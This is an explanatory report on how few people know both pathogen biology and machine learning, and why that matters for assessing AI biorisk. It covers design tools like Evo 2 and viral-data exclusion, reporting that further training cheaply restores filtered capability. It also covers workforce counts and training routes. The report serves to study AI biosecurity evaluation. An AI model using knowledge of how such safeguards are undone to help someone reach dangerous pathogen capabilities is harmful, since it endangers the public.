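# The scarcity of experts fluent in both biology and machine learning

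## The two kinds of knowledge and the work that needs both

Biosecurity is the work of preventing, detecting and withstanding the deliberate or accidental release of harmful biological agents. Part of it now concerns artificial intelligence, because AI models can explain laboratory methods, predict what a mutation does to a protein and write DNA sequences that no known organism carries. Developers and governments want to know whether a particular model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. An assessor needs some knowledge of machine learning, which covers how to build and test such models, and some knowledge of pathogen biology, which covers how disease-causing organisms infect, spread and cause harm. The biology includes experience of handling these organisms in a laboratory. People often complain that hardly anyone has both kinds of knowledge. How true this is depends on which models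 they mean and what they count as having both.

### Chatbots and design tools

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, handles many subjects through ordinary language. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules or genomes. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" to distinguish the risks of these tools from those of general-purpose models.

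Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2, a prominent design tool from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners, on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, as they describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. During training, the model predicts the next letter of a sequence, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce its error. Once trained, it can score how plausible a sequence is (a mutation that makes a gene much less plausible has probably damaged it) or write new DNA letter by letter. Scientific American reported that scientists at Stanford and Arc have used such models to generate new viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody has published a demonstration of an AI-designed human pathogen working in a laboratory, according to a recent review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

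Sandbrink argued that chatbots lower the barriers to misuse, because they might explain to a novice what an expert already knows. He thought design tools increase the harm that misuse could do, because they might let a skilled group make something worse than nature has produced. At the time, he called these risks largely speculative. Chan and colleagues, with three more years of evidence, conclude that AI does make people more capable, though mainly in work done on a computer and much less at the laboratory bench.

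The two kinds of model also had different users. In *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Batalis judged from the tools of autumn 2023 that using a design tool took both scientific and programming skill, because the user had to pick a biological target, choose and set up the right tool, compare its suggestions, and then make and test the molecule. That barrier is falling because general-purpose models can now operate biological models for the user. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude designed new binding proteins by itself, and the proteins worked in experiments. An assessor who understands only one of the two kinds of model will therefore miss part of what a combined system can do.

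The output of a biological design tool is harder to check than a chatbot's. Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Biologists*, point out that any fluent reader can check the grammar of a chatbot's sentence, whereas the "grammar" of biological sequences is largely unknown. When a design tool does well on a test, it may have captured a general principle of biology or only a shortcut that works on that test, and the output does not show which. A virologist can judge a chatbot's answer about viruses by reading it, but would find it much harder to judge a string of several thousand DNA letters, as would anyone else.

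### What counts as fluency

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, have terms for partial knowledge of this sort. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) distinguishes contributory expertise, which is enough skill to do original work in a field, from interactional expertise, which is enough understanding to question and follow its specialists without being able to do their work. The second term came out of Collins's fieldwork. Collins was not a physicist, but from the mid-1990s he spent years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and he got into technical arguments with them. In one, he pressed the director of the LIGO project on whether the team understood noise in its small prototype well enough to build the full-sized detectors.

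Collins and Evans (2015) explain in *Expertise Revisited I* that such a person has an understanding that shows in conversation and not in practice. Under their "strong interactional hypothesis", someone with enough immersion in a field's talk could in principle pass for a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture, admit that it is hard to prove or disprove, and now think it needs some modification. They also suspect that the ability fades without regular contact with people who do the work, which would matter a good deal in a field that changes as quickly as machine learning. They object to people who claim interactional expertise without showing how they earned it. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a summary of their scheme, ranks knowledge from papers below interactional expertise because a reader may not know what people in the field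 consider important.

For AI and pathogens, this gives three levels of knowledge. A few people do original work in both fields, and have trained biological models as well as grown viruses. Others do original work in one field and can question work in the other, such as a virologist who has worked with model builders long enough to suspect that a test's answers had slipped into the training data. People at the third level follow both fields secondhand, through papers, briefings and the assurances of colleagues.

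Someone fluent in both fields can judge a technical claim in either without relying on someone else's word. People at the highest level can do that, unlike those who follow at second hand. The middle level, interactional expertise, is arguable. Someone at this level can find the weak point in an argument but cannot repeat the experiment, and Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) hold in *Expertise revisited II* that in many circumstances a purely interactional expert should not exercise the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility. It seems reasonable to count the middle level as fluent for most purposes, since original work in one field brings some feel for how results go wrong in another. But any count of fluent people will depend heavily on that decision.

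A reviewer in American Scientist objected that the scheme works when one specialty is clearly relevant, but less well when several compete. Several do compete here. Collins and colleagues have a partial reply, which starts from the Chernobyl fallout on sheep pastures in Cumbria, in the north of England. Government scientists thought the problem was about isotopes, soil and vegetation, so they did not consult the farmers, who knew how sheep live on those hills. Deciding which kinds of expertise a question needs is therefore itself a technical judgement, and specialists can get it wrong. An AI developer who thinks the question is about a test score may never notice that it needs a virologist.

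### An example: viruses left out of the training data

Suppose a developer leaves viral sequences out of a genome model's training data and says that this makes the model safe. Such exclusions are common for design tools, partly because the usual safeguard for chatbots, refusing requests, doesn't work for them. Chan and colleagues note that a model that reads and writes DNA has no representation of the user's intent and no mechanism for refusing.

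Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, from yeast to humans) out of the training data for the Evo 2 model. They then reported that the model predicted the genomes of these viruses poorly, that its scores for mutations in proteins of human viruses bore no relation to laboratory measurements, and that its output was effectively random when testers tried to make it generate such proteins. They did not call the model safe, and they warned that further training might undo the measure.

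A machine-learning researcher can check much of this, including whether the developers really removed the sequences and their near-duplicates, and whether the model does worse on viruses. Choosing a baseline for that comparison is harder. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that viral proteins occupy their own region inside protein models whether the developers excluded them or just had few of them, so a poor score on viruses is weak evidence that an exclusion had any effect. The right baseline is an otherwise identical model trained on all the data.

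In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of protein models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They included viral proteins in the training data for one model in each pair and excluded them for the other. Excluding viral proteins reduced performance on them while leaving performance on other proteins almost unchanged, and the gap widened as the models grew. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance with little compute.

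A virologist would begin with the list of excluded viruses. Excluding viruses by host requires knowing which hosts each one infects, and the public records are inconsistent. *ViroBench* (2026), a test collection for viral genomics, had to reduce more than 8,000 host descriptions to eight categories. Hosts can also change. A virus that now infects another mammal may later infect humans, so a list of "viruses that infect eukaryotes" is very different from a list of "viruses that infect humans". Yet Chan and colleagues describe the Evo 2 exclusion in terms of viruses known to infect humans, and so does a commentary, *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Both descriptions are narrower than the developers' own, and someone who read only these accounts would have no reason to notice.

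The virologist would also ask which viruses contribute most to an average. In the largest model that Maiwald and colleagues tested, a single family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three quarters of the drop in the ability to predict viral proteins, apparently in part because the unfiltered model had been best at that family. For some other families, the ability to predict mutation effects hardly dropped at all. Excluding viruses also does nothing about disease-causing bacteria.

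Calling a model "safe" implies that its lower score would make it less useful to someone who meant harm. In the same 3-billion-parameter model, the exclusion cut the agreement between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The machine-learning researcher can confirm that figure and the virologist can say which properties make a virus dangerous, but neither can say alone whether the drop removes any help that would have mattered. That depends on how good a prediction must be before it saves laboratory work, and on how much a determined user could improve the model. Maiwald and colleagues state that they measured capability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and that no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which AI models are scored) yet connects the two for models of this class.

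In the meantime, developers fill the gap with arguments that their models pose little risk. *Protein Set Transformer*, which presents a model trained on viruses, rates the biosecurity risk as low partly because only 0.2% of the training viruses infect humans and so probably had little influence on what the model learned. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* acknowledges that its training data include human pathogens, but bases its safety argument on the type of model, which produces numerical summaries of sequences for later analysis and does not generate new genomes. Both arguments are plausible, but each infers the level of danger from a fact about data or design, and judging how well that inference holds takes expertise in both biology and machine learning.

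### Where the judgement comes in

Similar gaps arise at several points in routine model assessment. A test designer has to choose tasks that measure a real biological ability and that a model cannot pass without it. Chan and colleagues warn that simple statistics, such as sequence length or the mix of letters, are enough to solve some sequence benchmarks. A biologist may not suspect this, and a machine-learning researcher may not know which statistics are biologically trivial.

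Running the test also takes judgement. A model connected to databases, software and laboratory robots can do more than the model alone, so the tester has to decide which set-up is realistic and then recognise a good answer. Refusals are a poor guide to risk. In one benchmark that Chan and colleagues describe, whether a chatbot refused did little to predict how risky the protein sequences it generated were.

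Then somebody has to interpret the result. Chan and colleagues compare two studies of novices. In one, people with a language model's help were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as people with only the internet. In the other, a randomised study of 153 participants, access to the models of mid-2025 did not significantly improve their completion of laboratory tasks. Anyone who quotes only one of these results to a minister will give a badly misleading picture of how much the models help novices.

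People who write rules need the same judgement, because they have to turn a biological worry into something a developer can measure. Chan and colleagues find that neither developers nor policymakers have settled which capabilities should count as most dangerous. Even a simple rule about training data involves a trade-off that takes knowledge of both fields to judge. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with different sets of viral data excluded. The narrowest exclusion they tested covered viruses that infect humans, and the broadest covered all viruses and anything closely resembling their proteins. In one of the mid-sized models, going from the narrowest to the broadest removed 42 times as many entries but increased the loss on viral proteins only about 1.6 times. Whether that further increase in loss justifies removing so much more data depends on what the additional viruses could do.

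### The scarcity claim, step by step

The complaint that too few people know both biology and machine learning is a chain of five claims, and evidence for one does little to support the next. For instance, a headcount may show that fluent people are rare without showing that any test is worse as a result.

1. The work needs both kinds of knowledge. This is weakest where questions divide cleanly between specialists, as much of the checking in the virus example did. It may hold for design tools more than for chatbots, whose answers a biologist can simply read.
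2. One person must hold both. A mixed team might do just as well. Collins and Evans argued in 2002 that when two groups combine what they know, only one of them needs interactional expertise in the other's field, which is a much lower bar than a team of people who can do everything.
3. Few people do. The answer turns on which level of fluency counts, and on how many posts there are to fill: two hundred people would be plenty for fifty jobs.
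4. Testing and policy suffer for it. Fluent people could be rare and do no damage by their absence, if poor tests come from haste, thin budgets or lack of access to the models. The evidence needed here is a bad test or a bad rule that a fluent person would probably have prevented.
5. Training or hiring can fix it. That fails if people take longer to train than the models take to change, if a newly learned second field fades once they return to their first, or if employers merely bid for the same few candidates.

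## Counts of people in the field

Nobody has published a count of people fluent in both machine learning and pathogen biology. Counts exist for related groups: people who work on catastrophic biological risk, people who work on AI safety, new PhDs in the relevant sciences, and people with permission to handle dangerous biological agents. Each of these counts includes many people who know only one of the two fields and misses some who know both.

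### The figure of 160

In 2026 a member of the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, counted about 160 people worldwide who work full-time on reducing existential biological risk. The author, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as cwbakerlee, takes that in practice to mean the risk that a pathogen kills everybody. He or she called the count rough and used it to argue that the field badly needs recruits.

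The count includes everyone at organisations focused on existential risk, even staff who care more about ordinary outbreaks. It excludes anyone for whom biosecurity is only part of the job, and anyone whose work helps somewhat but does not aim directly at existential risk. The author published these rules but did not list the people or organisations counted or explain how the count was done, so nobody else can repeat it or estimate its margin of error. The figure is better than a guess because a funder's staff see much of the field, though they probably see less of government laboratories and of countries where the funder makes few grants.

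The count of 160 is an imperfect guide to how many people are fluent in both fields. It excludes a virologist who spends a day a week checking an AI company's tests, and an engineer who tests models for both biological and cyber risks. It also covers much work that requires neither field. The same author's list of urgent projects includes stockpiling respirators, enlarging national food reserves and working out how a household could turn a bedroom into a clean room. The author calls it a common misconception that good biosecurity work requires a background in biology, and sees commitment, judgement and initiative as the main bottleneck. Some of the 160 are presumably fluent in both fields, but nobody has said how many.

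The figure has already started to circulate without its exclusions. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a recruiting essay by a staff member of the Centre for Effective Altruism, reports that "it's estimated" that around 160 people work full-time on existential risk from engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules). A reader could easily mistake this for the size of the whole biosecurity workforce, or even for the number of people able to assess AI models.

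### AI safety workers

The nearest equivalent count on the AI side is about 1,100 full-time equivalents in AI safety, where two people working half time count as one. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 in technical research on making AI systems behave as intended and about 500 in non-technical work, mostly policy and advocacy. In 2022, the same author estimated 300 and 100.

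Unlike the 160, this estimate came with an explanation of how it was made. The author listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations, looked at team pages, LinkedIn and research output, and then made what the author calls an intuitive guess at each organisation's headcount. Several readers checked the result. One found an organisation listed twice. Another thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 in the table. A third noticed that the author's revisions to past years were all upward, and suggested that the current technical figure might be 50 to 100% too low.

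The author's reply only partly answers that last point. The older version modelled each organisation as growing steadily from one person, while the new one uses its present size for every year since its founding. The new method inflates the figures for past years but doesn't affect the current one. The author also said that the new version covers more organisations, and if each new search finds groups that the last one missed, the latest has probably missed some too.

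The roughly sevenfold difference between the estimates for AI safety (1,100 people) and existential biological risk (160) does not mean a great deal, because the two fields are defined so differently. The AI estimate includes campaigners, forecasters and 50 people at the European AI Office, whereas the 160 excludes everyone who works on lesser biological threats. Counts of AI safety organisations also differ. The Coefficient Giving author compares the 160 people with "something like 200+" AI safety organisations, a number the author got by asking the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 and then cross-checking with a colleague. The 2025 analysis had 119 entries, with several organisations on both of its lists, and a year of growth at the rates it reports (24 to 30%) would not close the gap.

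Very little in the AI safety estimate relates to biology. Its technical categories include interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), evaluations and AI security, but none for biological risk. The American research organisation RAND, which has studied how AI lowers the barriers to acquiring dangerous pathogens, is not in either table. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Batalis wrote the explainer on AI and biorisk, is listed with 20 people, and the UK's AI Security Institute has 75 across the two tables. The estimate doesn't break down either figure by subject, so it can't be used to count the biologists at either organisation.

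### The map of organisations

Biosecurity also has a public map, biosecurity.world, which Pham, Swan, Andréoletti and colleagues launched with about 120 organisations (*Announcing biosecurity.world*). The volunteers who run it assess each candidate against inclusion criteria and record their decisions in a spreadsheet, which they offer to share on request. Users can filter the entries by location and by whether an organisation focuses on global catastrophic biological risks. The compilers warned at launch that the list was incomplete and skewed heavily towards the United States, and to a lesser extent towards Britain and the rest of Europe.

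The rules select organisations, so a large institute and a two-person charity each count once. The map also covers a much wider field than the figure of 160. If both covered the same field, the average organisation would have 1.3 staff.

The criteria for inclusion in such lists tend to change. *Map of the biosecurity landscape* (Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues, 2023) began with organisations working explicitly on global catastrophic biological risks and later widened its list. Listing individual scientists is even harder. For *Database of potential technical biosecurity PhD advisors*, DeTurk, Pearson and Thelen found only occasional explicit mentions of biosecurity and struggled to find consistent criteria. They generally included only laboratories that had already published directly on a relevant topic, and expected that many more were doing work that could apply. Anyone trying to list people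 fluent in both biology and machine learning would have the same difficulty, since hardly anyone describes themselves that way on a web page.

### Degrees and clearances

Official statistics cover much larger groups and are compiled more carefully. In the United States, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys people as they complete a research doctorate. The figures below come from its *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate and sex* and cover the 2024 academic year (July 2023 to June 2024).

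| Field of doctorate | US doctorates, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Bioinformatics | 186 |
| Computational biology | 158 |
| Microbiology, general | 258 |
| Microbiology and immunology | 282 |
| Virology | 91 |
| Artificial intelligence | 295 |
| Data mining and machine learning | 220 |
| Computer science | 1,772 |

Bioinformatics and computational biology together produced 344 new doctorates, and general microbiology and virology together produced 349. Virology alone accounted for only 91 of the 58,131 doctorates in all subjects, though many people who study viruses will have earned doctorates classified under other subjects. Similarly, many machine learning doctorates are counted among the 1,772 in computer science.

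Between 2014 and 2024, yearly doctorates in bioinformatics, biostatistics and computational biology rose from 465 to 805, while those in microbiology and immunology fell from 1,133 to 1,092, according to NCSES. Biostatistics is the largest field in the first group, and a biostatistician who designs drug trials may know no more about pathogens than a computer scientist does. If knowledge of pathogens is scarcer than machine learning skill, this growth will have done little to relieve the shortage.

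NCSES estimates that in 2023 about 15,600 people with doctorates in microbiological sciences were employed in the United States, as were 7,150 with doctorates in biomathematics, bioinformatics and computational biology.

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who in the United States may possess, use or transfer biological agents and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. In 2024 it had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 active security risk assessments of individuals. This is the closest thing to an official register of people with access to dangerous pathogens, and it is a count rather than an estimate. But the assessment is a security check and does not test a person's knowledge. The programme also covers agents that do not directly concern human health. African swine fever virus and two bacteria that attack crops are among the agents most often registered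 with its agricultural arm. The count can also miss scientists who work only on human pathogens outside the regulated list, because they do not need clearance.

All of these degree and clearance figures are American. The AI safety estimate also covers the British and European bodies already mentioned and a few Chinese groups, including a 10-person group at Peking University. It relies on team pages and LinkedIn, so it probably misses many others in China. Comparing degrees across countries would also require care, because even two NCSES tables for the same year give different figures for the bioinformatics group, 736 and 805, as they use different lists of fields.

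### Why the totals do not combine

These figures do not show how many people belong to two groups at once. NCSES records each graduate under a single field, so someone who trained a neural network on influenza sequences for their thesis may be counted as a virologist, a computational biologist or a computer scientist, but only as one of them. Adding the rows for virology and machine learning gives 311 people, nearly all of whom may know only one of the subjects. Adding figures from different sources is less reliable still, because a virologist with a doctorate, a security clearance and a job at an organisation on the map would be counted three times.

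Multiplying the share of life scientists who know machine learning by the share who know pathogens doesn't reliably show how many know both. Suppose one in twenty can judge a machine-learning claim and one in twenty knows pathogens well (both shares are invented). Multiplying gives one in 400, which is correct only if knowing one subject makes a person no more or less likely to know the other. Someone who sequences viruses for a living has good reason to learn some machine learning, which would push the true share up, while long specialised training could push it down.

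Degrees are also an uncertain sign of what people know. According to NCSES's *Data source*, a research doctorate prepares students to make original contributions in a field of study, which is close to what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise. But a doctorate is evidence about only one field at one date. A bioinformatician may have spent a whole career on cancer genomes without handling a pathogen, and one who graduated in 2010 did so before today's language models existed. Counting doctorates also misses some expertise, because many people learn a second field after their doctorate, and the survey excludes physicians who treat infectious disease but have only a medical degree.

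Analysts still use degrees as a proxy because they have no better measure. The RAND Forecasting Initiative wants to estimate how many people in the world have the capability to cause a pandemic, so it asks forecasters to predict future US doctorates. It thinks virology graduates are likely to have the skill for consequential work on high-risk pathogens, but its question covers all of microbiology and immunology. In 2024 there were 1,092 doctorates in that broader category and 91 in virology. Degree counts can indicate a trend, but they are a poor basis for a headcount when the choice of category changes the total twelvefold.

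### Estimating the overlap from two lists

Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use for fish and birds, can estimate the size of a group that nobody can list in full. Two people separately list everyone they can find who is fluent in both biology and machine learning, then use the number of names the lists share to estimate the total.

Call the unknown total N. The first list has n1 names, so it has caught a fraction n1/N of the whole group. If the second compiler worked independently, the first list should also have caught about that fraction of the second compiler's n2 names. With m names on both lists, this gives m/n2 = n1/N, and rearranging gives:

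N = n1 × n2 / m

In a hypothetical example, one list has 60 names, the other has 50, and they share 20. The estimate is 60 × 50 / 20 = 150 people. The two lists together hold 90 different names, so about 60 people would be on neither list. Even if everything else about the method is right, chance alone means the usual margin of error runs from roughly 110 to 185 people.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the two lists are independent. If both compilers start from the same conference, mailing list or circle of friends, their lists will overlap too much, making m too large and N too small. If the two invented lists had shared 30 names, the estimate would have fallen to 100, even though the actual number of fluent people was unchanged.

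The same thing happens when some people are easier to find than others, even if the compilers work independently. If 100 of 200 fluent people are well known and have a 50% chance of appearing on any given list, and the other 100 are obscure and have a 10% chance, each list will have about 60 names. About 26 names will appear on both lists, nearly all of them from the well-known half, so the formula gives 138, which mostly reflects the size of that half. Fluent people who work in classified programmes, or in companies that publish little, could be missing from every list, in which case no formula can recover them.

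The existing biosecurity lists would fail this test badly. Alix Pham contributed to the 2023 landscape map and also helped build biosecurity.world. Pham and colleagues took candidate organisations from earlier collections, including a job board, a list from the training organisation BlueDot Impact and the database of PhD advisers. That was a sensible way to build a directory, but a large overlap between the new map and its predecessors would mainly show that the compilers had read each other's work.

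The estimate can also be too high. If one compiler searched only virology departments and the other only machine-learning conferences, their lists might share 10 names instead of the 20 that independent lists would have shared, and the estimate would double to 300. Misspelt names and changes of surname also raise the estimate, because they hide matches.

The formula also can't be applied to the 160 and the 1,100, because it requires two attempts to list the same group, and these are lists of biosecurity staff and AI safety staff. The names on both lists would be a partial count of people who work in both fields, and might not include anyone who could judge a technical claim in either.

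### The range that remains

The published figures allow a very wide range of estimates. The two most relevant pools of employed American doctorate holders, in microbiological sciences and in the bioinformatics group, total about 22,750 people. If one in a thousand of them were fluent in both biology and machine learning, the United States would have about 23 such people. One in a hundred would make it about 230, and one in ten nearly 2,300. These shares are assumptions because nobody has measured the real one, and the pools leave out computer scientists who have learned pathogen biology. The highest estimate is hard to believe if fluency means doing original work in both fields, but easier to believe if it includes microbiologists who can find the weak point in a machine-learning paper.

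NCSES could narrow the range without much extra work. Its *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* already breaks down each field by main work activity, including computer applications, and *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers working in science occupations* breaks down fields by occupation. The number of people with microbiology doctorates who now work mainly with computers would give a rough idea of how many have moved from biology into machine learning, though most computer applications have nothing to do with machine learning.

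A better count would use two lists of names from sources that have little contact with each other. CSET's *Exploring AI Methods in Biology Research* describes a set of 29,000 publications on AI and biology. Many are about topics such as cancer detection or microscope images, but a compiler could pick out those on pathogens and list their authors. Heads of laboratories registered to handle dangerous agents could supply the second list by naming colleagues who understand machine learning, without seeing the first. Interviewers would then question a random sample from both lists about a real claim in each field, such as whether removing viral sequences from a model's training data had made it safer, and reduce the estimate by the share who failed.

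## Career records: which fields such people come from

The NCSES tables give the field of each doctorate but not what its holder studied, so course catalogues and training-grant descriptions are more informative. The most likely sources of people fluent in both machine learning and pathogen biology are computational biology, protein design and bioinformatics, because all three combine biology with computing. The relevant branch of bioinformatics is pathogen genomics, the study of the genomes of disease-causing organisms. But the usual training in each of these fields leaves out something that an assessor of AI models would need.

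### Computational biology

Computational biologists use mathematics and software to study living things. MIT's *Doctor of Philosophy in Computational and Systems Biology* requires one core course, one biology course from a list of six, and one computational course from a list of four. The biology options are biochemistry, genetics, molecular biology, cell biology, immunology and neuroscience. Immunology is the closest to the study of pathogens, but it mainly covers the body's defences. Two of the computational options focus on machine learning, and the other two are systems biology and a course on genomes, networks and evolution. A student can meet the biology and computational requirements without taking a course devoted to pathogens or to deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind chatbots and design tools.

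Students can study both subjects at MIT, where electives include deep learning, the molecular basis of infectious disease, and the genomics and evolution of infectious disease. But the thesis accounts for 252 of the degree's 374 units, so what a graduate knows depends mostly on the research topic, and few of the available topics seem to involve pathogens. The abstract of MIT's National Institutes of Health training grant, *Graduate Training in Computational and Systems Biology*, does not include infectious disease among its examples of faculty research, which are gene regulation, precision medicine, molecular biophysics, biological networks and machine learning, and cancer.

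Other universities have different requirements. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh run a joint doctoral programme that requires machine learning, advanced algorithms and laboratory methods, plus one life-science elective and two open electives. Pittsburgh lists five specialisations for the open electives, including biological images and computational genomics, but none is about pathogens. Washington University in St. Louis' *Computational & Systems Biology, PhD* (2026) requires algorithms and genomics, and the student and an adviser choose three advanced electives. In the University of Virginia's *Program Overview*, machine learning and public health genomics are both electives. Two people with the same degree title may therefore have very different knowledge of machine learning, and neither needs to know much about pathogens.

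Graduates have many other career options. The Carnegie Mellon–Pittsburgh programme, which had 91 students when Carnegie Mellon last described it, has produced data engineers, software engineers, machine-learning engineers, professors and chief executives. The University of Pittsburgh highlights two alumni, a software engineer at Google and the founder of an immunobiology company. Universities choose such examples to attract applicants, and these come without figures for how many graduates took each path or work on infectious disease.

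The profession's own standard doesn't ensure that someone knows both biology and machine learning. *The ISCB competency framework v. 3* (Brooksbank, Brazas and colleagues, 2024) sets out what the International Society for Computational Biology expects of people in ten kinds of job, on a six-level scale from knowing facts to evaluating work. A bioinformatics researcher should reach the top level in at least one technical area of the life sciences, but any area will do. A software developer needs only the second level, comprehension. The framework treats artificial intelligence and machine learning as part of a broad data-science competency that also covers classical statistics. An employer who hires to this standard will get someone competent in biological data, but will still have to ask what that person knows about neural networks and viruses.

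### Protein design laboratories

Protein designers work with one of the main kinds of biological design tool, so they are the biologists most likely to understand how such tools work and fail. Students can approach protein design through a broader degree at MIT or in the Carnegie Mellon–Pittsburgh programme. At MIT, they can meet the computational requirement with a linked pair of courses on machine learning and its use in molecular engineering, and can take protein engineering as an elective. Pittsburgh's nearest specialisation, computational structural biology, covers how a protein's sequence determines its shape and function, and includes research on protein folding, protein–DNA binding and drug design.

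This training is about molecules, but a pathogen also has to enter a host, multiply, get past the immune system and reach another host. A protein designer can judge whether a new protein will probably fold and bind to its target, but may have no basis for saying whether the change would make a virus spread faster. In the review *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, Wheeler describes protein design as the most advanced ability of today's biological design tools. Wheeler also notes that a toxin that cannot copy itself acts more like a chemical weapon, and that experts still disagree about whether anyone could design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.

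Protein designers have taken some interest in the risks. Wheeler mentions a 2024 statement from the protein design community on the responsible use of AI, but signing it does not show that a person has studied pathogens. There is little evidence on where people from these laboratories go to work. The University of Pittsburgh says that alumni of its joint programme work in universities, biotechnology, pharmaceutical research and AI-driven healthcare, but it does not list protein specialists separately.

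### Pathogen genomics

People in pathogen genomics sequence viruses and bacteria to follow outbreaks. Most of their computing consists of assembling genomes from fragments, finding mutations and working out which infections are related, rather than machine learning. They may therefore not be the best candidates, even though they know disease-causing organisms and use computers all day.

*Mapping pathogen genomics training provision* (Matimba, Garson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 81 courses, using details organisers supplied between 2021 and 2023. Bioinformatics or data analysis featured in 72% of the courses, and sample preparation and sequencing were also common topics. Beginners' courses made up 58% and advanced ones 6%. Most courses lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and only 7% had a quiz or written exam. The survey went out through one professional network, and British and American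 providers ran 63% of the courses, so the figures may not hold for training elsewhere.

American public health courses have a similar emphasis. The PGCoE Network's *Workforce Development and Education* offers free introductions to mutations, transmission and the family trees of pathogens, with courses on sequencing strategy and study design to follow. Laboratories seem to want similar training. In the Association of Public Health Laboratories' *Infectious disease training needs assessment summary report* (2023), 40% of respondents asked for training in modern sequencing and 32% for bioinformatics. The report did not list machine learning separately.

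Many people in this field learned the computing on their own. *Building Pathogen Genomic Sequencing Capacity in Africa* describes fellows on one training scheme, most of whom had first degrees in biological or biomedical science. Before they arrived, 23% were entirely self-taught in genomics or bioinformatics and 14% had no training in either. About 80% reported expertise in laboratory basics such as extracting genetic material. Public health institutions employed 48% of the fellows and universities or non-profit research centres employed the other 52%, so none worked for a company. *Harnessing genomic and bioinformatics for surveillance of pathogens in Africa* (Kingpriest, Bok and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 training programmes and found that most were short, typically 2 to 14 days, and often depended on foreign funders. Other studies in the review reported limited expertise and the loss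 of trained people.

In the Evo 2 example, someone from pathogen genomics could probably have questioned the list of excluded viruses, but perhaps not the choice of baseline model. Their gap in machine learning may be easier to close than the protein designer's gap in pathogen biology, since anyone with a computer can practise machine learning, while experience with dangerous pathogens requires a suitable laboratory and often a security check. But sequencing experience covers only part of pathogen biology, since extracting genetic material from a swab teaches a person little about growing a live virus.

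### People who change fields

Some people start in machine learning or statistics and move towards biology. Richard Moulange took a doctorate in biostatistical machine learning at Cambridge and in 2023 joined a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where he was the only person working on biology. He became a contractor for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and later its AI–biosecurity policy manager. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said the fellowship had worked out well for him, perhaps because few people combined AI and biology at the time.

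Moulange's doctorate was already partly about biology, so he had less to learn than an engineer who had only trained chatbots. His later work has been in policy, and his job title doesn't imply laboratory experience with viruses. He doesn't put technical knowledge first. Asked what the work needs besides expertise in AI and biology, he named above all a security mindset, the habit of looking at a system and asking how to break it.

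The opposite route starts with pathogens or biodefence (defence against biological attack). Stephen Turner has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. Turner (2026) recounts in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that he began as an academic in the University of Virginia's medical school, worked for many years on US government projects at the contractor Signature Science, and then returned to the university's School of Data Science. Over the following year he read widely on AI and biosecurity, including model tests, experiments with human novices and attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from models, and turned his notes into a review first meant as a primer for new members of his laboratory. His account shows how a specialist can take up a neighbouring literature in mid-career, though not how much machine learning he already knew from his earlier jobs.

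Moulange thinks biosecurity people are easier to find than those who also keep up with AI. He still meets biosecurity experts who say hands-on laboratory know-how is a barrier AI cannot overcome, but who have never heard of the best-known test of whether models have some of that know-how. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that someone with long experience in biodefence may still follow machine learning only through other people's accounts.

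Some careers fit neither route neatly. Wheeler works in a university department of microbes and infection in Birmingham, England, and has also consulted on AI safety and biosecurity for Google DeepMind, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. The consulting appears in the conflict-of-interest statement of a journal article, and a search by job title or degree would have missed it.

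Moulange, Turner and Wheeler are not a representative sample. They are visible because they give interviews, write newsletters or publish reviews, and all three found work that uses both fields. A virologist who studied machine learning for two years, found no job that needed it and went back to virology would leave no such public record.

Collecting a proper sample of careers is feasible. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* used ordinary web searches to find the current roles of 2,035 of 2,284 former trainees of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (89%), and detailed career paths for 71%. Someone could do the same for everyone who finished a doctorate in virology or computational biology in a given year, and count how many had moved into the other field.

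### Why few people combine fields

Part of the explanation is the time it takes to become good at even one field. *Barriers to Interdisciplinary Research and Training*, which is about the brain and behavioural sciences, lists long, deep training in a single field among the traditional obstacles, along with the difficulty of building a career outside one discipline. Universities also tend to promote people within departments. In a survey for a 2004 report on interdisciplinary research, university provosts ranked promotion first among five major impediments on their campuses (Klein, 2017).

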